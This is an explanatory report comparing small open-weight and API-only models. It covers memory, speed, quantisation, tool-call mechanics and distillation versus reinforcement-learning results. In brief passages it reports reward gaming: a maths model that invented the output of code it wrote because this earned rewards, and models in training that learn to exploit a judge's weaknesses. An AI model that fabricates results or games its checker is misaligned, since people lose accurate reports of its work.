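# Small open-weight models: how their reasoning and tool use compare with API-only systems, and what follows for control

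## What a small open-weight model is and what it takes to run one

Small open-weight models are language models that anyone can download and run on a laptop or a single graphics card. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but often keeps the training data and code private. The developer of an API-only, or closed, model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text to the model through an application programming interface (API) and receive text back, so every request passes through the provider's machines.

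Open-weight models are not always small. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released two open-weight models in November 2026. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, according to Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*; Inkling 2 Mini has about 26 billion and runs on a laptop. Despite the names, only Mini is small enough to run on a personal computer. A claim that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones may therefore be based entirely on models too large for a personal computer.

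There is no agreed threshold for "small". Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, put it at 1 to 12 billion parameters, occasionally 20 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines it by what fits on one top consumer graphics card after compression, which is 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. The hardware definition is better for questions of control because it covers the models that people can run without anyone else's servers. By that definition, the limit in 2026 is about 40 billion parameters, and it will rise as cards gain memory.

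"Frontier" means the most capable models available at a stated date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in June 2023. In late 2026, frontier models include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.2, and Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor* reports that Inkling 2 Mini does not match them.

### Memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in fast memory, either on the graphics card or in the memory that a laptop's processor and graphics unit share. Developers usually release each weight at 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB, more than any consumer card holds. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, and at 4 bits (half a byte) the same model takes 13.5 GB.

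Real files are somewhat larger because they also store a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, or 14.6 GB for this model. Google lists the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, its family of open-weight models, at 69.9 GB at 16 bits, 34.9 GB at 8 and 17.5 GB at 4, including a 20 per cent allowance for loading. The Indian Express reports that Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer shrinks from over 55 GB to under 20 GB at roughly 4 bits (*Meta launches Muse Glimmer*, 2026).

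The weights are only part of the bill. To produce the next token, a model compares it with all the tokens before it, an operation called attention. Recomputing the whole text at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores two lists of numbers for each past token in each layer of the network, a key and a value. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with every token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

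The 2 stands for key and value, the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation, and the head dimension is the length of each list. With 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit values, each token takes up 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB. A text of 32,768 tokens needs 8 GiB. (A GiB is about 7 per cent more than a GB.) Sharma and Mehta's printed version of this formula omits the head dimension, so in this example it would give 1/128 of the correct figure.

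The model needs about 22.6 GiB of memory: 12.6 GiB for the weights, 8 GiB for the cache and the roughly 2 GiB that Epoch AI allows for supporting software. By Epoch AI's accounting, an RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB, which is slightly too little, and an RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, which is enough. At 131,072 tokens, the cache alone would need 32 GiB, more than either card has. The larger Gemma 4 models accept up to 256,000 tokens, but running them at that length requires enough memory to hold the text.

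Storing the cache at 8 bits halves its size. According to the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models, Gemma 4 alternates ordinary attention layers with layers that attend only to a fixed stretch of recent text. Those layers need to cache only that stretch. Cache sizes vary so much between designs that ceilings like Epoch AI's are best read as rough. Epoch AI assumed 6.6 GiB of cache for about 8,000 tokens at 8 bits, whereas the model worked through above would need 1 GiB. Epoch AI's limits are therefore too strict for such a model at short lengths, and too generous for someone who feeds in whole books.

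A trillion-parameter open model is too large to run at home on any of these assumptions. At 4 bits, its weights take 500 GB, which requires sixteen 32 GB cards, not counting the cache. Even Inkling 2 Small would take almost 300 GB. A few workstations with very large shared memory come close, but at a price few households would consider. Most people who use a model of this size use it through a company that hosts it, much as they would use a closed one.

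### Speed

Generation is slow mainly because the chip must fetch every weight from memory for each new token. It uses each weight only once per fetch, so fetching takes far longer than multiplying. The maximum speed, which real systems don't reach, is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the number of bytes fetched per token. A card that moves 1.8 TB a second can generate at most about 130 tokens a second with 13.5 GB of weights. The chip must also fetch the cache, so the limit falls to about 80 tokens a second when the cache holds 32,768 tokens.

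Quantisation therefore speeds up generation as well as saving memory, since a 4-bit model moves a quarter of the bytes that a 16-bit one does. Hosting companies also have an advantage over a lone user on a laptop, because they can generate the next token for many customers each time they read the weights. Speculative decoding gives the lone user some of the same benefit. A tiny draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Google supplies a draft model with every Gemma 4 model and claims much faster generation with no loss of quality.

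A mixture of experts has a larger effect on this calculation. Part of each layer is split into many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The Gemma 4 model called 26B A4B has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, so each token uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that means fetching about 2 GB per token, which raises the theoretical limit on the same card to 900 tokens a second. Other delays keep actual speeds well below that limit, but the design still makes the model faster.

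Using fewer parameters per token does not reduce the memory a model needs. The next token may use different experts, so all 26 billion parameters have to be in memory. Google lists 14.4 GB for this model at 4 bits, not far below the 17.5 GB for its 31-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. An owner could leave a giant mixture of experts on disk and fetch only the experts needed for each token, but this would be slow. If a trillion-parameter model uses 30 billion parameters per token, then at 4 bits each token requires reading 15 GB, which takes about two seconds from a drive that delivers 7 GB a second. An answer of 20,000 tokens would take half a day. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would help, though hardly enough for interactive work.

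Inkling 2 Mini takes another approach, called looping. It sends each token through the same layers several times, which gives it the equivalent of 48 layers of processing without storing weights for 48 layers, according to Xataka. The model occupies about 20 GB and suits machines with 32 GB. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "Looping allows the model to reason longer." By the arithmetic above, memory is scarcer than computation on a local machine, and looping saves memory by using more computation.

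### Small models from 2023 to late 2026

The table gives total parameters. Dates up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's data, and the date for Gemma 4 comes from ApX's *Gemma 4 26B A4B*.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral | 7 billion |
| April 2024 | Phi-3 Medium | Microsoft | 14 billion |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | Google | 27 billion |
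| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B | Alibaba | 33 billion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | 33 billion |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 30B-A3B | Alibaba | 31 billion, about 3 billion per token |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20B | OpenAI | 22 billion |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 (two largest) | Google | 31 billion; 26 billion, about 4 billion per token |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion |
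| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26 billion |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the model reviewers compared Inkling 2 Mini against, is also among the strongest small open-weight models of late 2026. Sizes grew quickly until September 2024 and then stopped growing, because the models have to fit on a consumer graphics card. Any improvement since then has come from something other than size. One source may be distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a much larger one, as DeepSeek's entry did.

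### One tool call, step by step

A language model on its own can only produce text. It cannot measure the temperature, check the time or open a file. Tool calls let it do these things indirectly. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* gives a very simple example of a tool call.

The software around the model, called the harness, first puts a description of a tool in the model's input. The description gives the tool's name (`get_current_temperature`), a sentence on what it does, and the one argument it requires, a location given as text. When the user asks for the temperature in London, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and the location "London", then stops. The harness reads the request, runs the matching code, which might query a weather service, and appends the result, say 15 °C, to the text. Then it runs the model again on everything so far. The model can now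 write an answer for the user or another request.

An agent repeats this cycle. The model requests an action, the harness executes it and returns the result to the model, and this continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. The model never contacts the weather service directly. All its actions go through the harness, so anyone who wants to log, refuse or confirm an action has to do it there.

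When the model requests a tool, it may name one that it does not have, garble the format, or fill in a wrong value. The harness can prevent the first two errors with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the declared format. Sharma and Mehta recommend using it at every step. Constrained decoding does not prevent wrong values, such as "Paris" in place of "London", because both fit the format.

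In its thinking mode, a model writes reasoning tokens before the request and again after each result, working out which tool fits or what the last result implies. Markers around this text let the harness hide it from the user. Like any other token, each reasoning token requires a pass through the weights and takes up space in the cache and in the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Epoch AI found in 2025 that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens of output. On the 27-billion-parameter model above, 20,000 tokens fill 61 per cent of a 32,768-token window, take up 4.9 GiB of cache and need two and a half minutes at the theoretical top speed.

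An agent accumulates much more, since the tool descriptions, requests and results also stay in the window. *QuantClaw* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single session with OpenClaw, a popular agent harness, can exceed 234,000 tokens. By the earlier cache calculation, that session would need 57 GiB of cache, more than four times the size of the weights. A local agent often fills its window before it reaches the limits of the model's ability. Harnesses make room by deleting old reasoning, summarising earlier steps or cutting long results short, but each of these can remove something the model needs later.

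### What quantisation costs

Prejzner (2026) writes in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* that small models are "almost never deployed at full precision". A developer's score at 16 bits therefore describes a slightly different model from the one on the user's laptop. How much the two differ depends on the task, and the difference is smallest on the short question-and-answer tests that earned 4-bit models their good reputation.

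Compressed models lose more accuracy on long texts. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compressed five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families in five ways and ran them on 9,700 test items. The two 8-bit methods lost less than one point on average, and the three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. On retrieval from texts of 128,000 tokens, the average loss at 4 bits reached 23 per cent, and losses were larger in languages other than English. The method that lost 6.9 points was the default in widely used software. With it, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 per cent on one multilingual retrieval test while the similar-sized Qwen 2.5 72B lost nothing, so the bit count alone is a rather poor predictor of the loss. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

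The most informative study for agents is *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* by Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They ran Gemma 4 and Qwen models of 9 to 35 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools. No final score changed significantly. Gemma 4 31B, for example, solved 66.7 per cent of the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4 per cent at 4 bits. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent. Nearly all the wrong names belonged to real tools on the customer's side, such as the switch for airplane mode.

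The score stayed flat because the benchmark ends an episode only after ten failed calls. The model recovered from a failure equally often at either precision, so it mostly had time to correct itself. When Jang and colleagues rescored the same episodes with a limit of two failures, the gap between the two precisions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. This is a projection from existing runs, and they say a new run under the stricter limit would settle it. Many real tasks, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, allow no second attempt, and for those the rescored result is a better guide than the original score.

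Their explanation is that rounding changes close decisions. Let *m* be the margin by which the model's score for the correct token exceeds its score for the strongest wrong one. Rounding changes this margin to *m* + *η*, where *η* is a small random error, so the choice flips only if *η* is negative and its magnitude exceeds *m*. Clear decisions therefore stay the same, but the model errs more often on decisions it already sometimes got wrong. This fits the finding that only 3 of the 1,646 out-of-list calls at 4 bits used a name that had never come up at 16 bits. It also fits the results for Qwen 3.6 27B, which rarely named a wrong tool at either 16 bits (0.38 per cent of calls) or 4 bits (0.47 per cent). The evidence is indirect, however, because the logs held no token probabilities. Repeating the list of tools in a prompt after a failed call cut the wrong calls from 1,646 to 82 and raised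 the 4-bit score to 71.3 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues think smaller models lose more performance at 4 bits. They tested six models of 9 to 744 billion parameters on 104 agent tasks and fitted a curve on which the loss shrinks with size. The largest model improved slightly, while among the small ones Qwen3.5-9B lost just under 4 per cent of its score and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B about 2 per cent. They describe the loss of mid-sized models as "typically within 2%", but their table shows the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash falling from 0.637 to 0.603, which is over 5 per cent. Six models are too few to establish a law, and GLM-4.7-Flash fits the curve poorly. The breakdown by task, averaged over all six models, is more useful for choosing a precision: coding and terminal work lost the most, while research and retrieval lost little or nothing.

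Performance drops sharply at some point below 4 bits. Prejzner tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on tool-use tasks with Polish instructions, and all three got much worse between 3 bits and 2. The best of them fell from completing 72 per cent of the tasks to under 5 per cent. An earlier run had seemed to show the drop between 4 bits and 3, but Prejzner found that the marking scheme had penalised harmless rounding in correct answers. The tasks all use one simulated weather service, so the drop may come at a different number of bits in other work.

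Compression to 8 bits appears safe in most of this evidence. However, *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that it sharply cut a research agent's success rate and multiplied its retries by 3.5, so the agent took longer overall even though each step ran faster. The compression method may partly explain this result, since it rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, whereas Jang and colleagues rounded only the weights. But it can't be the whole explanation, because one of the 8-bit methods in the long-text study also rounds both and did little damage on average. Differences in scoring may also account for part of the disagreement. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two older small models recovered from tool failures. With a single prompt, the 4-bit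 version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit version, the same, or 28.3 points lower, depending on which tasks were counted.

Most owners have little choice but to run a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, because at 8 bits it takes 27 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card and leaves little room for cache on a 32 GB one. They can, however, choose a model made with quantisation-aware training, in which the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it. Google offers such versions of Gemma 4 and says they perform almost identically to the 16-bit originals. The Gemma 4 31B whose wrong tool names doubled in the telecom test had been compressed in the ordinary way, after training, so repeating the test on Google's version would help check that claim.

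## Training experiments on reasoning

Since small models stopped growing, most of their progress has come from better training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Further training then teaches it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers have three main ways of teaching this to a small model. They can train it on a stronger model's solutions, train it to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token, or let it attempt problems and reward the answers that a program finds correct. Published experiments have given conflicting results about which works best. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in how good the stronger model was, how hard the questions were and how long an answer the test allowed.

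### Learning from written solutions

The simplest form of distillation needs only text. A large model, the teacher, answers many questions, and its answers, with the reasoning included, become training data for a smaller model, the student. At each position in a solution the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ)]

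Here *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's *t*-th token, given the question and all the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore mostly changes the student's predictions where it would have written a different token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much a small model can gain this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek used R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to generate 800,000 training samples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of questions that the fine-tuned Qwen models answered correctly, with results for R1 and for GPT-4o, a closed model from May 2024 that did not reason at length.

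| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

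AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at doctoral level, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics and in its rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but scored lower than both on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek claimed in its paper that this student outperformed "the best closed-source models", but OpenAI's o1, a closed model that, unlike those two, reasoned at length, had already scored 79.2 per cent on AIME. These models are all far behind the frontier of late 2026. The lasting result is that a 32-billion-parameter student came within about 10 points of a teacher twenty times its size on every test in the table.

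Much of this effect can be achieved with far fewer than 800,000 examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a solution to each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre graphics cards.

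The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, closing about half of the gap to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Its GPQA score rose from 49.0 to 56.6. Muennighoff and colleagues then added budget forcing. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and inserts the word "Wait", and the model continues and sometimes finds its own mistake. This raised the AIME score to 56.7, a gain of only two problems out of 30, and the GPQA score to 59.6. The gains flattened out after about six insertions, and too many insertions sent the model into loops.

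The automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 training solutions as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, takes it as evidence that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. That reading is plausible for this model, which solved 84 per cent of MATH-500 before the experiment, but it tells us less about a 3-billion-parameter model with weaker pretraining. The choice of examples also mattered. Picking 1,000 at random, or only for length or variety, lowered the AIME score by around 30 per cent on average, while training on all 59,000 added little.

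### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not need a teacher. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one, by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The most common version of the method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

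advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage. Training raises their probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to its size. If an answer contains a pointless detour but ends in the right number, training therefore reinforces the detour too.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are correct, such as +2.65 if it is the only one of the eight. If none or all of the answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

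A weak starting model therefore wastes most of its attempts. A model that solves a type of problem 25 per cent of the time will produce no correct answer in 10 per cent of its groups of eight. That share rises to 66 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, and to 92 per cent at 1 per cent. Larger groups help, but each extra answer takes as much computation as the last.

DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6 per cent of AIME problems, which was a strong enough start for training. After 10,400 training steps, with 16 answers per question, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without having been shown examples. DeepSeek also rewarded it for putting its reasoning between the right markers, so even when all 16 answers to a question were wrong, the model could still learn the format from them, though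 not the mathematics.

DeepSeek had much less success with small models. Early runs on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the answers became repetitive as they lengthened. The company saw gains only when it moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the capacity of the starting model, but size can't be the only factor, because the same paper reports a success with a 7-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, against 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning probably worked here because pretraining had made the model good enough at mathematics to succeed occasionally.

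DeepSeek then compared the two methods at 32 billion parameters. It gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions. This model reached 47.0 per cent on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, while the model distilled from R1 reached 72.6, 62.1 and 57.2. DeepSeek concluded that small models should learn from larger ones, since reinforcement learning alone requires enormous amounts of computation and may still produce weaker results.

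This advice is sound for anyone who can download a teacher model, but it leaves out the work of training that teacher. R1-Zero's training alone used about 5.3 million answers from a 671-billion-parameter model, and R1 needed several further stages.

### Why a later experiment found the opposite

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues reported in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) that reinforcement learning usually beats distillation. They trained each of eight base models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, in both ways on the same questions. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and two sets of competition problems. The researchers lacked the computing power to combine the two methods on models above 3 billion parameters.

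| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
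| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |

Reinforcement learning outperformed distillation in seven of the eight cases. Its lead was small on the general Qwen models, between 1 and 4.5 points, and very large on Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which tended to write Python code and then make up its output. Because this often produced the right answer, reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

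These results show that even a 0.5-billion-parameter model can benefit from reinforcement learning if the questions are easy enough. Javaheri and colleagues gave their weaker models questions of medium difficulty, which such models solve often enough to produce groups of answers that are useful for training. DeepSeek had evaluated its early small models on AIME, where even GPT-4o solved under 10 per cent of the problems.

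The teachers also differed greatly. DeepSeek's students learned from a 671-billion-parameter model that reasoned at great length. In the later experiment, the teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters (1.5 billion for the smallest student), and its skill came from the same kind of reinforcement learning. The student could therefore have learned most of what this teacher had to offer directly from the checker.

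Javaheri and colleagues got worse results when they tried stronger teachers on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The average score fell from 80.1 to 76.1 with the 14-billion-parameter R1 student as teacher, and to 54.4 with Qwen3-14B. A smaller teacher helped slightly, and they point to earlier findings that students struggle to learn from much more capable models. But all their tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens. R1 averages 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition problems, so a student that imitates this style may reach the limit before it answers. The scores fit this explanation. The student of Qwen3-14B still got 83.5 per cent on the short word problems of GSM8K but only 38.2 on MATH-500, where the student of the original teacher got 75.4. Rescoring the same models with a 32,000-token limit would show how much of the loss was due to the cut-off.

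The amount of data also differed. Each student in the later experiment trained on one solution per question, in a single pass, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 selected samples. This difference may matter less than the choice of teacher, because more solutions per question and more passes through the data made little difference to the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The comparison between the two methods is still unequal when they use the same questions, because reinforcement learning involves many attempts at each question and far more computation.

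Javaheri and colleagues compared 32-billion-parameter models that other groups had released. DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6 per cent, and a Qwen2.5-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.4. A third model, trained with an older reinforcement-learning recipe, averaged only 85.1, perhaps because its training questions were too easy (the case in the worked example above where all eight answers are correct). Whether reinforcement learning beats distillation at this size therefore depends on which reinforcement-learning model is used in the comparison.

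On MATH-500, DAPO's model scored 91.6 per cent, the same as DeepSeek had reported for its own 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 90.2, while DeepSeek had reported 94.3 for its distilled model. If these are the same model, as the name suggests, the two methods changed order only because the distilled model scored lower in the later test. A short limit on answer length could have caused that. MATH-500 is also too easy to separate strong models well. In DeepSeek's comparison, the two methods differed by 2.7 points on MATH-500 and 25.6 on AIME.

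So the two papers are compatible. Distillation probably gives more than reinforcement learning when the teacher is much stronger and the student has room to reason at length, and less when the teacher is only slightly better and answers are short. A developer can also use both. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled students substantially, and left it out only to isolate the effect of distillation. The combination had the highest average in all five cases where Javaheri and colleagues could test it. Its advantage over reinforcement learning alone was 0.5 to 1.3 points on the Qwen models, which is close to noise, but more than 6 points on the Llama and Gemma models.

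They also sampled 256 answers to each question to measure the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. Distillation raised this chance more than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy more. This suggests that the order works because distillation turns some questions that the student consistently failed into ones it occasionally gets right, so the groups then contain differences that reinforcement learning can learn from.

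### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A written solution shows which token the teacher picked at each position, but not how close the alternatives were. If the teacher's weights are available, the student can learn from its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The usual measure of how far the student's probabilities *S* are from the teacher's *T* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two versions:

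forward KL = Σ *T*(*a*) log [*T*(*a*) / *S*(*a*)]

reverse KL = Σ *S*(*a*) log [*S*(*a*) / *T*(*a*)]

Each sum runs over all possible next tokens *a*. Both are zero when student and teacher agree completely, but they penalise different errors. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.495 to each of two good continuations and 0.01 to a bad one. One student gives 0.35 to each good continuation and 0.30 to the bad one. Another gives 0.98 to one good continuation and 0.01 to each of the others. The forward KL is 0.31 for the first student and 1.59 for the second, so training on it would favour the first, which chooses the bad continuation 30 per cent of the time. The reverse KL is 0.78 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so it favours the second, because it penalises probability on a bad continuation more heavily than the loss of a good one.

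Javaheri and colleagues use this difference to explain their results. They prove that training on written solutions is, on average, the same as minimising the forward KL, and that reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety minimises the reverse KL to an imaginary teacher that gives only correct answers. A small student that can't reproduce everything its teacher does will therefore make more mistakes after distillation than after reinforcement learning, but will keep more ways of reaching an answer. The proofs apply to the training objectives, and an actual training run may fall well short of optimising them.

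On-policy distillation combines the strengths of ordinary distillation and RLVR. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position, given what the student has written so far. Training lowers the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions at every position. In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it never learns how to continue after its own mistakes. On-policy distillation corrects those mistakes where they occur. It also provides feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for the whole answer. But the teacher may assign high probability to a line of reasoning that leads to the wrong result, and the training objective does not check for this.

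Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, added such a check. Their method compares the teacher with a frozen copy of the student from before training, *R*. For each answer in a group, it computes how much more probable the answer is under the teacher than under *R*. It then calculates the correlation *c*, between −1 and 1, of these values with the checker's verdicts. If the answers that the teacher rates highly also tend to be correct, *c* is positive, and the student should go further in the teacher's direction. If they tend to be wrong, it should hold back. In place of the teacher's probabilities, the student learns to match a target proportional to

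*T*(*a*)^(1 + *λc*) × *R*(*a*)^(−*λc*)

where *λ* sets the strength of the adjustment and is 0.25 in the main experiments. With *c* at zero, this is ordinary on-policy distillation.

The teacher was a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning, which averaged 64.2 per cent on eight mathematics tests. One student was the same Qwen3-4B without that training, set to answer without a separate thinking phase. Its average rose from 36.0 to 64.7 with ordinary on-policy distillation and to 66.4 with the new method, slightly above the teacher. The other student, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 26.5 to 50.9 with ordinary distillation and to 53.3 with the new method. The table gives its starting average as 31.0, but the eight individual scores average 26.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from on-policy distillation itself, and the new method adds 1.7 points for the larger student and 2.4 for the smaller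 one. Simply adding RLVR to the teacher's signal as a second objective improved the average by less than 0.1 points for either student.

Training records for the smaller student also show how often the problem in the worked example arises. With four answers per question, about 65 per cent of the groups were all correct or all wrong, and using eight answers reduced this only slightly. Plain RLVR would have provided no training signal on those questions, but the teacher's probabilities still provided one for every token, which probably explains much of the method's efficiency.

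### Beyond mathematics and code

Nearly all this evidence comes from problems whose answers a program can check. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and DeepSeek avoided using a trained model as judge for reasoning tasks because the model in training learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a model as judge for questions without a known answer. A stronger model reads the student's reasoning and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether it is right, and the relative probability of "Yes" becomes the reward. Combined with ordinary checking on questions with known answers, this reward improved models of under 1 billion parameters by 5 to 10 points over checking alone, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model by about 1.5. The tests were again mathematical, so they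 do not show that a judge would work for essays.

Even within computing, the gains from reinforcement learning depend on how easily a program can check the work. DeepSeek's training doubled its large model's AIME score, from 39.2 per cent for the ordinary version to 79.8 for R1. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the score rose only from 42.0 to 49.2. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to slow tests, which limited how much reinforcement learning it could do on software tasks. R1 also could not use tools, although reinforcement learning can reward tool use too.

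A model can't reason its way to a date or a name that its weights don't contain. R1 answered 30.1 per cent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 24.9 per cent for the version without reasoning training. On the Chinese equivalent, R1 scored 63.7 per cent and the version without reasoning training scored 68.0. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including the small gpt-oss-20B and models trained on R1's outputs, and found that more thinking time does not make up for missing knowledge.

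A smaller model has less room for facts, and the scores of R1's students are consistent with this. The 1.5-billion-parameter student achieved 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 47 per cent of its score on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the figures were 97 and 87 per cent. GPQA is an imperfect measure of knowledge because poor reasoning also lowers a model's score, and none of these experiments compared factual recall alone across model sizes. A small model with a search tool could look up some of the facts it lacks, if it can recognise when it needs to.

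The best small models also depend on another developer's large model. DeepSeek relied on R1 to train its student models, and Muennighoff and colleagues relied on Gemini. On-policy distillation has stricter requirements, because the student's developer must be able to read the teacher's token probabilities and, in the usual form, both models must share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues note that this rules out closed teachers that return only text. Closed laboratories also try to stop others from distilling their models, so the most useful teachers for small open-weight models are large open-weight ones.

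The 4-billion-parameter student outscored its teacher by only about 2 points, and that teacher was no larger than the student. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 11 points below its teacher. DeepSeek wrote that progress beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, which few developers can afford. The company also found that the web pages in its own base model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which gave that model some help.

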